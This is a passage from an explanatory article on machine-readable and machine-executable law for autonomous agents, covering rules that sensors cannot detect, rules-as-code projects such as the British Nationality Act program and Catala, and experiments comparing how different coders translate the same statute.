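# Machine-readable law and autonomous agents: obeying legal rules that cannot be observed

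## Legal rules that sensors cannot detect

Machine-readable law is law in a structured form that software can retrieve and parse. Interest in it has grown with the number of machines that act without a person approving each step: driverless cars, delivery drones, robots, and software agents that buy, book and send messages for their users. The law applies to what these agents do, but many legal rules are unobservable, meaning that an agent cannot tell from its sensor readings or other inputs that the rule exists or what it requires. One proposed remedy is to publish such rules as data or code that agents can look up.

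Suppose a driverless van has a parcel to deliver on a shopping street at half past eight on a Tuesday morning. A council order reserves the loading bay ahead for permit holders from seven to eleven on weekdays. A lorry knocked the sign down last week and nobody has replaced it, but the order is still in force. The van's cameras detect an empty bay of the right length.

Better cameras would not help here, because there is nothing at the kerb to photograph. The rule is not on display.

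Even if the operator loads every parking order in the city into the van's memory, compliance still depends on whether the van has a permit and whether that permit is valid today. These are unobservable facts, meaning facts that a rule depends on but no sensor can detect. The council records them in a register, not in the parking orders.

Suppose instead that the van has no copy of the order and stops unlawfully in an empty bay. Its sensor record is the same as for a lawful stop. By contrast, when a vehicle misjudges a gap, its logs show a collision or a hard stop that engineers can trace back to the mistake. The company gets a ticket some time later if a parking officer passes, but otherwise the breach goes uncorrected and the van will stop there again the next day.

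### When a missing sign excuses the driver

In many places the van's operator would escape a penalty, because legislators and judges have long held the authority responsible for a missing sign. London Tribunals' *Burrows*, a parking-appeal decision, recounts the 1967 case of a motorist who parked in Brighton at six in the morning, on a side of the street where a restriction began at nine. The council altered the signs to show this only after he had left his car, and the High Court allowed his appeal against conviction. In *Macleod v Hamilton*, a Scottish case of 1965, one judge went further and held that a parking order has no effect until the council puts up the signs. On that view the order in the example would arguably not be in force, so the example works only in a jurisdiction where the order binds without a sign.

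Such rules are common. The New York State Senate's *Obedience to and required traffic-control devices*, section 1110 of the state's traffic law, bars enforcement of a provision that requires a sign when the required sign is missing or illegible. Under the same subsection, a provision that does not mention signs takes effect without any. The excuse therefore covers only the rules that legislators tied to a sign, not the general rules of the road. No driver in the British cases had read the order in a database beforehand, so the 1960s judges had no reason to consider whether a missing sign should still excuse an operator whose van holds a digital copy.

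### How human drivers know the rules that nobody posts

Drivers are expected to know some speed limits in advance and to infer from the absence of a sign that they apply. According to *Speed limit signs*, official British guidance, the limit in areas with street lighting, except on motorways, is 30 mph unless signs show otherwise, and 20 mph in Wales. The House of Commons Library's *Roads* explains that the law does not permit councils to post 30 mph repeater signs where street lights stand no more than 200 yards apart.

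Safe Driving for Life's *What's the speed limit and how to work it out?* explains how to infer the limit from the road, which drivers learn before they get a licence. Regular street lighting usually means 30 mph. Without lighting, the limit for a car is usually 60 mph on a single carriageway and 70 mph on a dual carriageway, while goods vehicles and buses have their own limits. A camera can detect lamp posts, but it cannot detect that they mean 30 mph in England and 20 mph in Wales, or that the limit also depends on the class of vehicle carrying the camera.

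American traffic law relies on the same kind of prior knowledge. *Needs for Traffic Regulation Data in Automated Driving System Development*, a study by the US Federal Highway Administration, describes traffic regulations as implicit in driving and often unmarked on the road. Its examples are default speed limits for classes of road, the permission to turn right on a red light, and "move over" laws that apply when emergency workers are present. Other duties are written for a driver with a human body, such as setting out reflective triangles behind a disabled lorry. The study's interviewees also pointed to standards of "reasonableness" and "caution" throughout traffic law. These standards have open texture, meaning that their wording leaves some cases undecided until someone judges them. People handle much of this through local custom, gestures and eye contact.

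European regulators have already had to address the gap between law and perception in a technical standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) governs intelligent speed assistance, the system in new cars that warns a driver who is speeding or holds the car back. It defines the "applicable speed limit" as the legal maximum for that road and category of vehicle, and the "perceived speed limit" as whatever the system obtains from signs, infrastructure signals or map data. According to the recitals, the two can differ because of missing or vandalised signs, bad weather, and "complicated and implicit speed restrictions". The Commission therefore keeps the driver responsible at all times and expects only a best effort from the system, but a driverless van has no driver on the road to take that responsibility.

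### Breaches that do not correct the agent

A human driver who gets a ticket outside a particular shop will usually remember the shop, but records from San Francisco suggest that a fleet of autonomous cars learns only weakly from its tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo received 589 parking tickets in the city in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026. The fines since January 2025 total $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounts for 577 of the tickets, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Waymo told Electrek that its software learns from every mile and that it is working with the city's transport agency. The safety researcher Phil Koopman replied, in effect, that fines of this size mean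 nothing to the company.

Many of the ticketed places probably had signs or painted kerbs, so the tickets do not measure how often the cars break unobservable rules. The fleet also grew quickly, and nobody has published the number of stops at each address, so 577 tickets could be a high rate or a low one. Nor do the counts show whether the car missed the rule or the company accepted the fine because legal kerb space is scarce. They do show that the behaviour can continue at one spot after hundreds of official notices, and they include only the breaches that somebody noticed.

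The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* reports a smaller version of the pattern, with tow-away zones accounting for 64 of Waymo's 83 citations in Austin. The outlet attributes this to a misjudgement that every car repeats because they all run the same software, which is plausible, though the citations alone do not prove it. The article also notes that enforcement comes after the fact because there is no driver for an officer to wave down.

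### Airspace and software

The limits of a drone zone exist only on charts and in data, because nobody can put up a sign at 300 feet. Some drones carry a system that compares their position with zone data from national authorities and alerts the pilot to a likely breach. *Geo-Zones*, a guide from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), calls this a geo-awareness system. Such data can make up for a rule being unobservable when the zone does not move.

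On 16 January 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned drones nationwide from flying within 3,000 feet laterally and 1,000 feet vertically of Department of Homeland Security facilities and "mobile assets", including ground vehicle convoys, so some of the restricted zones move. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Petition for Review of an Order of the Federal Aviation Administration* (2026), filed for a Minneapolis photojournalist, objected that some of those vehicles are unmarked cars and that a pilot cannot check in advance whether one is nearby. FAA staff seem to have shared this concern, as Savino's *FAA Replaces Controversial Roving Drone TFR NOTAM After Legal Challenge* quotes an internal message conceding that "any flight carries the risk of inadvertent violation".

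In April the agency replaced the ban with advice to avoid flying near such operations and dropped the threat of penalties. A spokesman told DroneLife (2026) that the change was "based on user feedback" but declined to say whether the lawsuit had played a part. The text of the ban had been public from the start, and any drone could have carried a copy. But pilots did not know where the vehicles were, and the government had an obvious reason not to broadcast their positions. Savino suggests a service through which vetted operators could check a planned flight against active restrictions, which would give them the missing information without changing the rule.

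Software agents can detect almost none of the legal rules that apply to them from their inputs alone. When an agent drafts a contract, copies a photograph or sends marketing emails, the text and images it works with rarely state the copyright, consumer or privacy rule that governs its next action. To learn whether a recipient agreed to receive an email, the agent would need access to someone's records. *Law-Following AI* proposes agents that refuse to take illegal actions for their users, and it relies on language models' ability to read statutes as ordinary text. Such an agent must still find out which statutes apply and whether their conditions are met.

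### Rules as code

Most work on making legislation usable by computers comes from a movement called rules as code, which aims to produce official coded versions of legislation, either during drafting or after enactment. The movement began in public administration. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, a primer for the OECD, credit much of the international interest to Better Rules, a New Zealand government project. For three weeks in 2018, a team of legislative drafters, policy specialists, business analysts and programmers tried to code two statutes, the Rates Rebate Act and the Holidays Act. The approach later contributed to a calculator for low-income ratepayers and a planning tool for parents. One finding, recorded in the short version of the primer, was that legislation is hard to code unless it was written with coding in mind.

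At present, each agency, bank and software vendor reads the same statute and writes its own program, and each can misread it in a different way. Mohun and Roberts argue that a single official machine-readable version would avoid the duplicated work, make results more consistent, and let policy makers model a rule's effects before enacting it. They also wrote in 2020 that they knew of no large-scale use, and that the legal status of the code and the correction of errors in it were open questions.

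There is disagreement about how far the coding should go. CRLP, the Computer-Readable Legislation Project of Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, describes a range that starts with marking up the "if", "and" and "or" of a provision to help a human reader, and ends with programs that produce compliance directly, such as a speed limiter in a self-driving car. Jersey's drafters prefer to stay near the markup end. They also observe that much work in the field concerns tax and benefits because many of the inputs there come from computerised registers. A vehicle has to get many of its inputs from the street, so a working rebate calculator is limited evidence that a vehicle could apply the rules on loading bays.

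The range contains a distinction that matters for agents. Machine-readable law need only be in a form that software can retrieve and parse. For the loading bay that could be a record with the bay's coordinates, the days, the hours and the class of permit. Machine-executable law is a coded version of a rule that a computer can run on given facts to reach a legal conclusion:

`stopping is forbidden IF in_bay AND weekday AND 07:00 ≤ time < 11:00 AND NOT valid_permit`

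A manufacturer given only the record still has to write this line itself, whereas one given the line has to supply only the facts. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) takes the second approach, which it calls "Law as Code" and says "goes beyond merely machine-readable formats". Under its proposal, the legal text would remain the binding source, and provisions that call for discretion or evaluation would stay marked as such in the code. If the code and the council's order disagreed about the bay, the order would prevail, and a van that followed the code but not the order would still have broken the law.

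### From the order to the van

Even a flawless line of code does not move a steering wheel. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, a study of a simulated robot arm, point out that research on coded law has traditionally worried about one correspondence, between the legal text and its encoding. A robot needs two more, from the world to the facts in the code and from the legal verdict to a constraint on movement. Outside a laboratory someone must also settle what the text means and get the current version to the machine, which makes five steps:

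1. Encoding: someone turns the council's order into data or code.
2. Interpretation: someone decides what the order leaves open, for instance whether a public holiday that falls on a Monday is a "weekday". Coders often do this in passing, without noticing that they have made a legal choice.
3. Delivery: the van receives the version in force this morning, from a source it can authenticate. This is the purpose of METR, a project for distributing electronic traffic regulations that CEN's *Introduction to METR* (2023) presented to a UN working party (and no relation of the AI evaluator with the same initials).
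4. Grounding: the van's software decides from sensor readings and records whether the facts in the rule are true, including its own position to within a wheel's width and the status of its permit.
5. Constraint on action: the verdict "forbidden" becomes a limit on what the van may do. The planner might discard every route that ends in the bay, or merely add a cost to such routes, and it needs some instruction for a van that is already parked there when the clock reaches seven.

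A mistake at any one of these steps can put the van in the bay unlawfully, even if the others go right. If each step came out right 95 times in 100, and the errors were independent, all five would come out right only about 77 times in 100. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones have to come from evidence where it exists. Evidence is also needed to show how far publishing law as data or code helps an agent obey rules it cannot observe, and which decisions people must still make.

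## How a statute is turned into executable code

To turn a statute into machine-executable law, a coder picks a provision, names the facts it depends on, separates its definitions from its duties, writes the rules, puts the exceptions in order and runs test cases. The coder often has to return to earlier steps because a later section of the statute shows that an earlier rule was wrong.

Not every provision is worth coding. New Zealand Government's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018), the Better Rules team's account of its trial, recommends coding provisions that contain a calculation, depend on factual information or prescribe a process that people repeat, such as the 14 steps for certifying raw milk as safe to drink. A section that sets up a public body takes effect once, so there is nothing to run. The council's order on the loading bay is a good candidate for coding.

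### The British Nationality Act as a program

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London coded most of the British Nationality Act 1981. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, explain that they chose it partly because it was fairly self-contained and had as yet no case law to complicate it. They used Prolog, a programming language whose rules have the form "A if B and C". Under section 1(1), a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or is settled in the country. In simplified notation, the first attempt at the citizen half of that sentence was:

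`citizen(X) IF born_in_UK(X, D) AND D ≥ commencement AND parent(P, X) AND citizen_on(P, D)`

The program works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it must establish each condition, and each condition may have its own rule. For example, one rule defines a parent as a father or a mother, and section 50 defines "settled". When the program reaches conditions that the act does not define, such as the date of Peter's birth, it prompts the user for them. These are the atomic facts of the coded statute. Vague conditions are also treated as atomic facts. For "good character", the group let the program assume the condition and return a qualified answer, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

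The coders had to revise the first version of the rule to fit the rest of the act. Section 1(3) concerns children who are not citizens under subsections (1) or (2), so the program had to record when a person became a citizen and under which subsection. Under section 50(9), a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under section 47, a child can become legitimate when the parents later marry. The coders therefore changed "P is a parent of X" to "P is a parent of X on date D" and revised every rule that mentioned parents. They write that once there were hundreds of rules, the difficulty of such a change was "largely a matter of luck".

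The coders also made at least one small legal decision. The act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as if the child met the conditions of section 1(1), which suggests citizenship from birth. Nobody is likely to know the child's exact time of birth, so the coders used the date of discovery, which they acknowledge only approximates the act.

Exceptions were difficult to encode. Section 11(1) makes certain people citizens, subject to an exception in section 11(2), so the coders ended the rule with the condition "NOT prevented by 11(2)". Prolog counts "not Q" as true when every attempt to prove Q fails. This method, called negation as failure, depends on a closed-world assumption, under which anything that cannot be proved from the program is false. It suits an exception whose cases the act lists in full. It fails for foundlings, who are citizens "unless the contrary is shown". If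 both parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does, treats the contrary as shown and refuses citizenship, which the act would grant. The group avoided the problem by having the user supply the negative facts.

Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. By December about 150 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the group estimated that the whole act would need about 500. Those two months are a fair measure of how fast such a statute can be coded, but the group tested the program on only a limited number of real and imagined people, so there is little evidence of how accurate it was.

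### Keeping the code in step with the text

When a statute changes, somebody has to find and update the code that depends on it. To make this easier, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, recommend isomorphism, a correspondence between the provisions of a legal text and the parts of its coded version. Their central requirement is that a reader can trace every item of code to one self-contained unit of the text. A coder may split one section into several rules but may not merge several sections into one rule. Suppose one section sets the pension age and ten others rely on it. If the coder copies the age into the rules for all ten, every copy has to be found and edited when the legislature raises it. Giving the age its own rule, which the others refer to, reduces this to one edit.

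Bench-Capon and Coenen's own project, a system for handling compensation claims against British Coal, shows how much editing there can be. Court judgments, new regulations, technical instructions, company policy and shifts in expert practice could together produce about 100 changes a year. Three developers, two of whom had never built a legal system, produced a pilot in six person-months. Bench-Capon and Coenen found this encouraging but accepted that one project could not prove the method's advantages.

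Marek Sergot, first author of the nationality paper, objected that repeated amendment leaves some statutes disorganized, and that code that follows them faithfully will be disorganized too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that the next amendment will be made to the disorganized text, and that the lawyers who check the code know the text in that order. Their reply is persuasive for a system that has to last for years. They concede that the extra analysis may not be worth it for a small or short-lived one.

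A statute can also have more than one isomorphic encoding. In *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon and Gordon encoded a fragment of German family law in three isomorphic ways. The law requires close relatives to support each other, with exceptions for, among others, people who cannot afford it or would suffer undue hardship. The first version treats each exception as an argument for the opposite conclusion, the second treats it as a reason the general rule doesn't apply, and the third mixes the two. None of them establishes that Max, who lacks the means, has a duty to support Gertrude. But they explain this result differently and imply different procedures. The first would suit an office that notifies every relative of an obligation and lists four grounds of appeal. The coder's choice can also affect who has to prove what, which may decide the case of a motorist who claims to hold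 a permit.

### Coding the loading bay

The nationality act mostly defines a status, whereas a parking order imposes a duty that people sometimes break. A logic cannot describe a parking offence if it treats "the van must not stand here" and "the van is standing here" as contradictory. Deontic logic avoids this with operators for obligation (O) and permission (P). O¬stand means that the van must not stand in the bay, and it can be true while the van is standing there, in which case the duty has been breached.

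Defeasible deontic logic combines these operators with defeasible rules, whose conclusions hold unless a stronger conflicting rule or an exception applies. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) defines a theory as D = (F, R, >), where F is the set of facts, R the set of rules and > a superiority relation that determines which of two conflicting rules wins. There are three kinds of rule:

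- A strict rule (→) always yields its conclusion when its conditions hold.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) yields its conclusion unless something stronger stands in the way.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but cannot establish one.

The operator ⊗ chains duties. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that b becomes obligatory if someone breaches a. Its counterpart ⊙ ranks permissions. A permission is strong if a rule grants it and weak if it exists only because no rule forbids the act.

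For the loading bay, suppose the order also requires any vehicle standing there unlawfully to leave. The coded rule is then:

```
s1:  weekday, between_7_and_11   →    restricted
r1:  restricted                  ⇒O   ¬stand ⊗ leave
r2:  valid_permit                ⇒P   stand
     r2 > r1
```

The first line is a definition, and the next two contain the duty and the permission. For a permit holder at half past eight, r1 and r2 both apply and conflict, and the last line gives r2 priority. Without that line, neither conclusion would follow. If the council later exempts vehicles that have broken down, the coder adds one rule and one priority without changing the others.

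Test cases should cover the ordinary situations and also the edges:

| Facts | Result |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 08:30, no permit, van approaching | Must not stand in the bay |
| Tuesday 08:30, valid permit | May stand (strong permission) |
| Tuesday 08:30, no permit, van already standing | In breach, and must leave |
| Saturday 08:30, no permit | May stand (weak permission) |
| Tuesday 11:00 exactly, no permit | May stand, if "to eleven" excludes eleven |
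| Tuesday 08:30, permit register offline | Must not stand |

The third case depends on the word "stand". If the coder had named the fact "stop", meaning the act of pulling up, a van that arrived at ten to seven would never have broken the rule and could stay all morning. The last case is another instance of the foundling problem. The van may have a valid permit, but the program cannot prove that it does and so treats the permit as absent. If the coder had written the exception the other way round, so that a van may stand unless its permit has lapsed, the missing record would have allowed the van to stand. This choice of default matters as much as the rule for an agent that depends on records for facts it cannot sense.

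If the council fines every unlawful stay, the fine needs its own rule and can't simply be added to the end of r1. Under ¬stand ⊗ leave ⊗ pay, the fine would fall due only if the driver also failed to leave, so a driver who stood unlawfully but left promptly would owe nothing.

Encoding even the permit exception requires interpreting the text. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) recounts how the American legal scholar Layman Allen puzzled over the word "unless" in a patent statute. "No standing unless the vehicle has a permit" bans vehicles without a permit, and it may also grant a right to vehicles that have one. Rule r2 encodes the reading that grants the right. On the narrower reading, r2 would be a defeater, which would lift this ban without granting a right, so the permit would not exempt a vehicle from a separate order closing the street for a parade. Allen counted eight possible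 readings of one section of the American Uniform Sales Act, but courts tended to adopt only one, so a logically possible reading need not be in dispute legally. The courts relied partly on the rest of the statute, which is unavailable to a program that contains only that section.

Some researchers would not code duties at all. In *Representing legislative Rules as Code*, Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2021) argue that coding a provision as an obligation represents an interpretation of what the rule does rather than the rule itself. They observe that most provisions only describe how other provisions apply, and their language, yscript, records the propositions in a statute and the links between them. This works well for an advice service, whose user reads the conclusion and decides what to do. An autonomous van must eventually determine its duty, so leaving the duty out of the code only postpones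 the interpretation.

According to *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022), exceptions can require cumbersome workarounds in Prolog, which is one reason researchers keep designing legal languages. PROLEG has built-in defaults for reasoning about burdens of proof, and s(LAW) returns several answers when a term is ambiguous or an official has discretion.

Logical English reads like ordinary sentences and translates into Prolog. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) uses it to encode the British Highway Code's rules on junctions. Simulated cars query the rules before entering a junction, while separate monitoring agents log possible violations. Rules that use "MUST", such as the rule to stop at a stop sign, are backed by statute, and breaking them is an offence. Many other rules use phrases such as "should" or "take extra care", and the coders expect to have to add common-sense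 rules that are not in the text to encode these. The simulated roads have two intersections. The cars' sensor readings are assumed to be correct, so the trial tested the rules but not whether the cars could recognise when a rule applies.

### Catala

The programming language Catala attaches code to a statute paragraph by paragraph. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko demonstrate it in *Catala* (2021) on section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profit from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Later paragraphs cap the exemption at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and deny the exemption to sellers who used it within the previous two years.

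Legislative drafters state the general rule first and the special cases after it, whereas programmers normally test for the special cases first. In Catala the coder keeps the drafters' order and marks each later rule as an exception to an earlier one, so a lawyer can check the code against the statute one paragraph at a time. The logic resembles the superiority relation in the loading-bay example. But Catala computes a value, such as a sum of money or a yes or no, and has no built-in operator for a duty or its breach, so it suits benefits and taxes better than parking.

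Merigoux and colleagues coded 27 articles of the law on French family benefits in about 1,500 lines. Their fresh reading of the text uncovered an error in the official implementation already in use, which is good evidence for the method.

Merigoux also worked on French income tax, but that project started from the tax authority's existing program. Grimmelmann reports that the tax code is about 3,500 pages long. The authority computes each bill with software written in its own programming language, which dates from 1990. The researchers reverse-engineered about 80,000 lines in that language and another 6,000 in C. They designed a cleaner successor language, M++, and a compiler that handles both the old language and the new one. A faithful copy of an old program also copies any legal mistakes in it, so someone still has to compare the program with the statute to find them.

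Catala's designers have proved the core steps of its compiler correct. The proof concerns the translation of Catala code into a running program, not the translation of the statute into Catala code. Merigoux (2022) writes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that the programmer is responsible for translating the statute, because the machine cannot do legal reasoning by itself.

### One month after 31 January

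Even the numbers and dates in a statute can require the coder to make a choice. Catala, the programming language designed by Merigoux and colleagues, stores a duration as a number of days, so the coder has to specify what "two years" means.

Suppose the council issues a loading permit on 31 January 2027, to expire one month later. February has no 31st day, and at least four expiry dates are defensible:

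- 28 February, the last day of the next month
- 1 March, the first day after the missing date
- 2 March, if a month is 30 days
- 3 March, if a month is 31 days, or if the three missing days of February carry over

At half past eight on Tuesday 2 March, the van is in the bay lawfully under the last two readings and unlawfully under the first two. Programming tools also differ in how they add a month to a date. For 31 January, JavaScript's standard date object gives 3 March and Excel's EDATE function gives 28 February, so two suppliers could disagree without either having considered how to count a month.

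If the coder always rounds down to the end of the month, adding one month twice can give a different date from adding two months at once. Two successive one-month permits run from 31 January to 28 February and then to 28 March, while a single two-month permit runs to 31 March. Many legal systems have a general rule for counting months, but the coder has to know that it exists and look it up, because it will not be in the parking order.

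### Drafting the text and the code together

If coding exposes ambiguities, it makes sense to code before the text becomes law. Home Office officials who had helped to draft the nationality act said much the same when they saw the Imperial College program in January 1984. The New Zealand trial tried the idea on two existing statutes. Each team first drew a concept model of the terms and how they relate, and a decision model of the questions to answer and the information each one needs. From these they wrote legislative text, pseudocode (structured English for programmers) and software side by side.

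The exercise was good at finding problems. The Holidays Act provides for four weeks of paid leave, but the team saw that "week" is based on a 40-hour job worked from Monday to Friday. For people with other schedules, it is unclear how much leave remains or how much a day off uses up. The team did not publish its redraft because it changed the policy.

The other team did publish its work on the Rates Rebate Act, which helps people on low incomes with local property taxes. The New Zealand Government report concludes that drafting in parallel eliminated translation errors, but the published examples contradict this. The text gives a simplified formula without brackets: income − 15,000 / dependants × 10% × rates paid. The Python code computes (income − 15,000) / (dependants × 10% × rates paid). For a household with an income of $25,000, two dependants and a $2,000 rates bill, the code gives a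 subsidy of $25, while the text gives minus $1,475,000 under the usual order of arithmetic. The code also counts a household with no dependants as having one, to avoid dividing by zero, which nothing in the text supports.

A second fragment, for residents of retirement villages, sets the variable for "has a residential unit" to false just before testing whether it is true, so the code as printed would reject every resident.

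The team called its software a very simple proof of concept, and nobody proposed to pay rebates with it. Still, the versions diverged even though the drafters and the programmer were working together on the same few lines. A handful of worked cases would have caught both problems. The models seem to have helped people agree on the law's purpose, but that agreement does not ensure that two versions of the law give the same answer.

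Mowbray and colleagues describe an alternative in which drafters write, from the start, a single text that people can read and a computer can run. Their group, which operates the free legal database AustLII in Sydney, has built a tool that converts legislation into yscript and includes a formal mode for drafting this way. With only one text, the statute and the code cannot conflict. The group accepts that people would still have to interpret vague terms. A formula with a misplaced bracket would also be the law until the legislature amended it.

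## What controlled experiments show about translation errors

The missing brackets in New Zealand's rebate formula are an example of a translation error, a difference between what a coded rule does and what the law requires. They were found because the team published the text and the code side by side. Most legal software is available only as a finished program, which rarely shows who made a mistake or why. Three groups of researchers have studied the coding process by asking several people to code the same law and comparing the results. They chose a speed limit, some sections of Australian copyright law and part of the US bankruptcy code.

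### One commute, 52 programs

Speeding is usually a strict liability offence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* explains that this means nobody has to prove what the offender knew or intended. A speed limit therefore looks easy to automate, because a program should need only the car's speed and the limit.

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti asked 52 programmers to write software that detects speeding in real driving data and issues tickets (Stanford CIS, *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws*). The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks (Ars Technica, *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013). They all received the same file of speed limits and the same speed readings from the on-board computer of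 a commuter's Toyota Prius. For this one drive, their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit.

The main reason is that the programmers had to decide what counts as one offence. Suppose a van records its speed once a second in a 30 mph zone. It travels at 33 mph for 40 seconds, at 30 for five seconds and then at 37 for 50 seconds. Each of these ways of counting is easy to program:

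| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One per reading above the limit | 90 |
| One per unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One per stretch above the limit, ignoring dips shorter than ten seconds | 1 |
| One per unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| One per unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

The first method also makes the result depend on the equipment. With ten readings a second, the same drive would earn 900 tickets.

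Some of the students noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Most officers tolerate 5 to 10 mph over the limit, which Hartzog described to Ars Technica as the difference between "law on the books and law on the street". An officer can decide at the roadside whether to be lenient. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, point out that programmers have to make all such decisions in advance. Authorities can make them deliberately, as with red-light cameras, which often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

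The range of results probably overstates how much the programmers disagreed, because the researchers gave them different instructions. They told one group to implement "the letter of the law". For another group, they wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and explained it aloud. The two extremes are also a poor guide to what a typical program did.

Much of the disagreement concerned the penalty rather than the duty. Programmers can build a driverless van that stays at or below 30 mph without settling whether 90 readings make one offence or 90. But they do have to decide on a tolerance if they want the van to keep up with traffic moving at 33 mph.

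### Three coders and the Copyright Act

*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) tested whether coders produce more similar code if they first agree on their terms. Three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on a coding project, took part over two weeks in late 2020. In the first week, each of them separately coded four exceptions to copyright infringement, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they first drew up a shared list of terms in a two-hour meeting, then separately coded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They had up to seven and a half hours each week and used Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic.

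To compare two coders, the researchers divided the number of items that the coders had in common by the average number in their two files. If A and B are the two sets of terms, the measure is:

`similarity = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)`

They applied it to terms and to complete rules, first in the files as submitted and then after cleaning them up by hand. The clean-up standardised capital letters and tenses, removed words such as "the", and repaired rules that would not run. These are the averages for the three pairs of coders:

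| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The article's introduction credits the rise from 4.27% to 57.64% to methods of validating the code, but both figures describe the files before the manual clean-up. Between the two measurements the coders had met, and in the second week they could copy names from the list they had just written. This made more shared names almost inevitable. Each coder had to write the rules alone, and the similarity of rules barely changed. An average of 1.01% amounts to about one rule that two of the three coders wrote identically.

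By contrast, the clean-up raised the first week's figure for terms ninefold without any meeting, so much of the original difference was evidently in spelling and grammar.

With only three coders, each person belongs to two of the three pairs, so one person's habits can shift most of the data. In the first week, one coder defined 106 terms and another defined 47. The researchers changed the provisions between weeks so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text, and they argue that familiarity therefore cannot explain the result. But the coders had a week's practice at the task by then, and the second set of provisions may have been easier to agree on. A second group of three who coded the same sections without a meeting would have helped to separate these explanations. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that the two weeks are not directly comparable and that the results do not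 generalise to other coders.

### Similar code can be wrong

Even a perfect similarity score would not show that the code was right, because all three coders could make the same mistake. One of the exceptions covers fair use of a work for "research or study". One coder treated this as a single term, while another separated research from study. An Australian court had considered the two separately in *De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler*, so the second version fits the case law better. If all the coders had used the single term, their similarity score would have risen even though their code was less faithful to the law.

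Conversely, different code can be equally correct. "If A or B, then C" can be coded as one rule or two, and both versions give the same answer.

Sometimes it is hard to tell which kind of difference a case shows. The Copyright Act gives owners of literary works, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals. One coder wrote a single rule with the condition "NOT computer program". Another wrote a general rule and made computer programs an exception to it. Witt and colleagues describe both as technically sound, and the two versions agree whenever the facts establish whether the work is a program. If the facts leave this open, however, they should give different results. In this logic a rule applies only if every condition has been established, so the first version would not grant the right and the second would. The same choice of default arises when a van's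 permit register is offline.

Checking legal accuracy requires comparing the coded rules with the statute and with how courts read it. The researchers began this by testing against a few decided cases, but did not calculate an error rate. They found one clear departure from the text. The act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair, and one coder recorded these as facts instead of obligations.

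They also sorted the difficulties that the coders met:

- Vague terms, such as "the ordinary course of a business".
- Unclear syntax. One provision refers back to "the first-mentioned work", and the coder has to work out which work that is.
- Lists that are not complete. In deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, a court must consider matters that "include" three named ones. Code that checks only those three shuts out the rest.
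- Links within the act, especially to its section of definitions, which affects almost every other section.
- Links to other statutes and to court judgments.
- Factual indeterminacy, where the answer depends on findings about a particular event that has not happened yet.

The coder can resolve many of these by looking up a definition or reading the leading cases. But factual indeterminacy persists even after the courts have settled what the words mean. Whether a news report gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work depends on that report and its circumstances, which no coder can know beforehand. The coder also cannot ask a judge in advance, because Australia's federal courts may decide only disputes about an immediate right, duty or liability. The coders marked such terms with an asterisk and a note that a person must decide.

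Whether a permit is valid is easier to deal with, because a register already records it. If the loading-bay order allowed vehicles to stay only as long as was reasonably necessary to unload, there would be no register to consult, and somebody would have to judge each stay.

### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy law

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) provide much better evidence about accuracy. They gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a web tool that would question users about their situation and predict whether the extract applied to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work, capturing screens, conversations and a copy of the code every 30 seconds.

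American bankruptcy can release people from many debts. The extract lists three kinds that survive: debts from fraud, embezzlement and similar wrongs; child support and alimony; and money owed for education, unless repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Escher and colleagues chose the extract because its structure is clear but the term "undue hardship" is vague. Courts all agree that the three kinds of debt are separate and that each debt needs its own assessment, but they apply two different tests for undue hardship.

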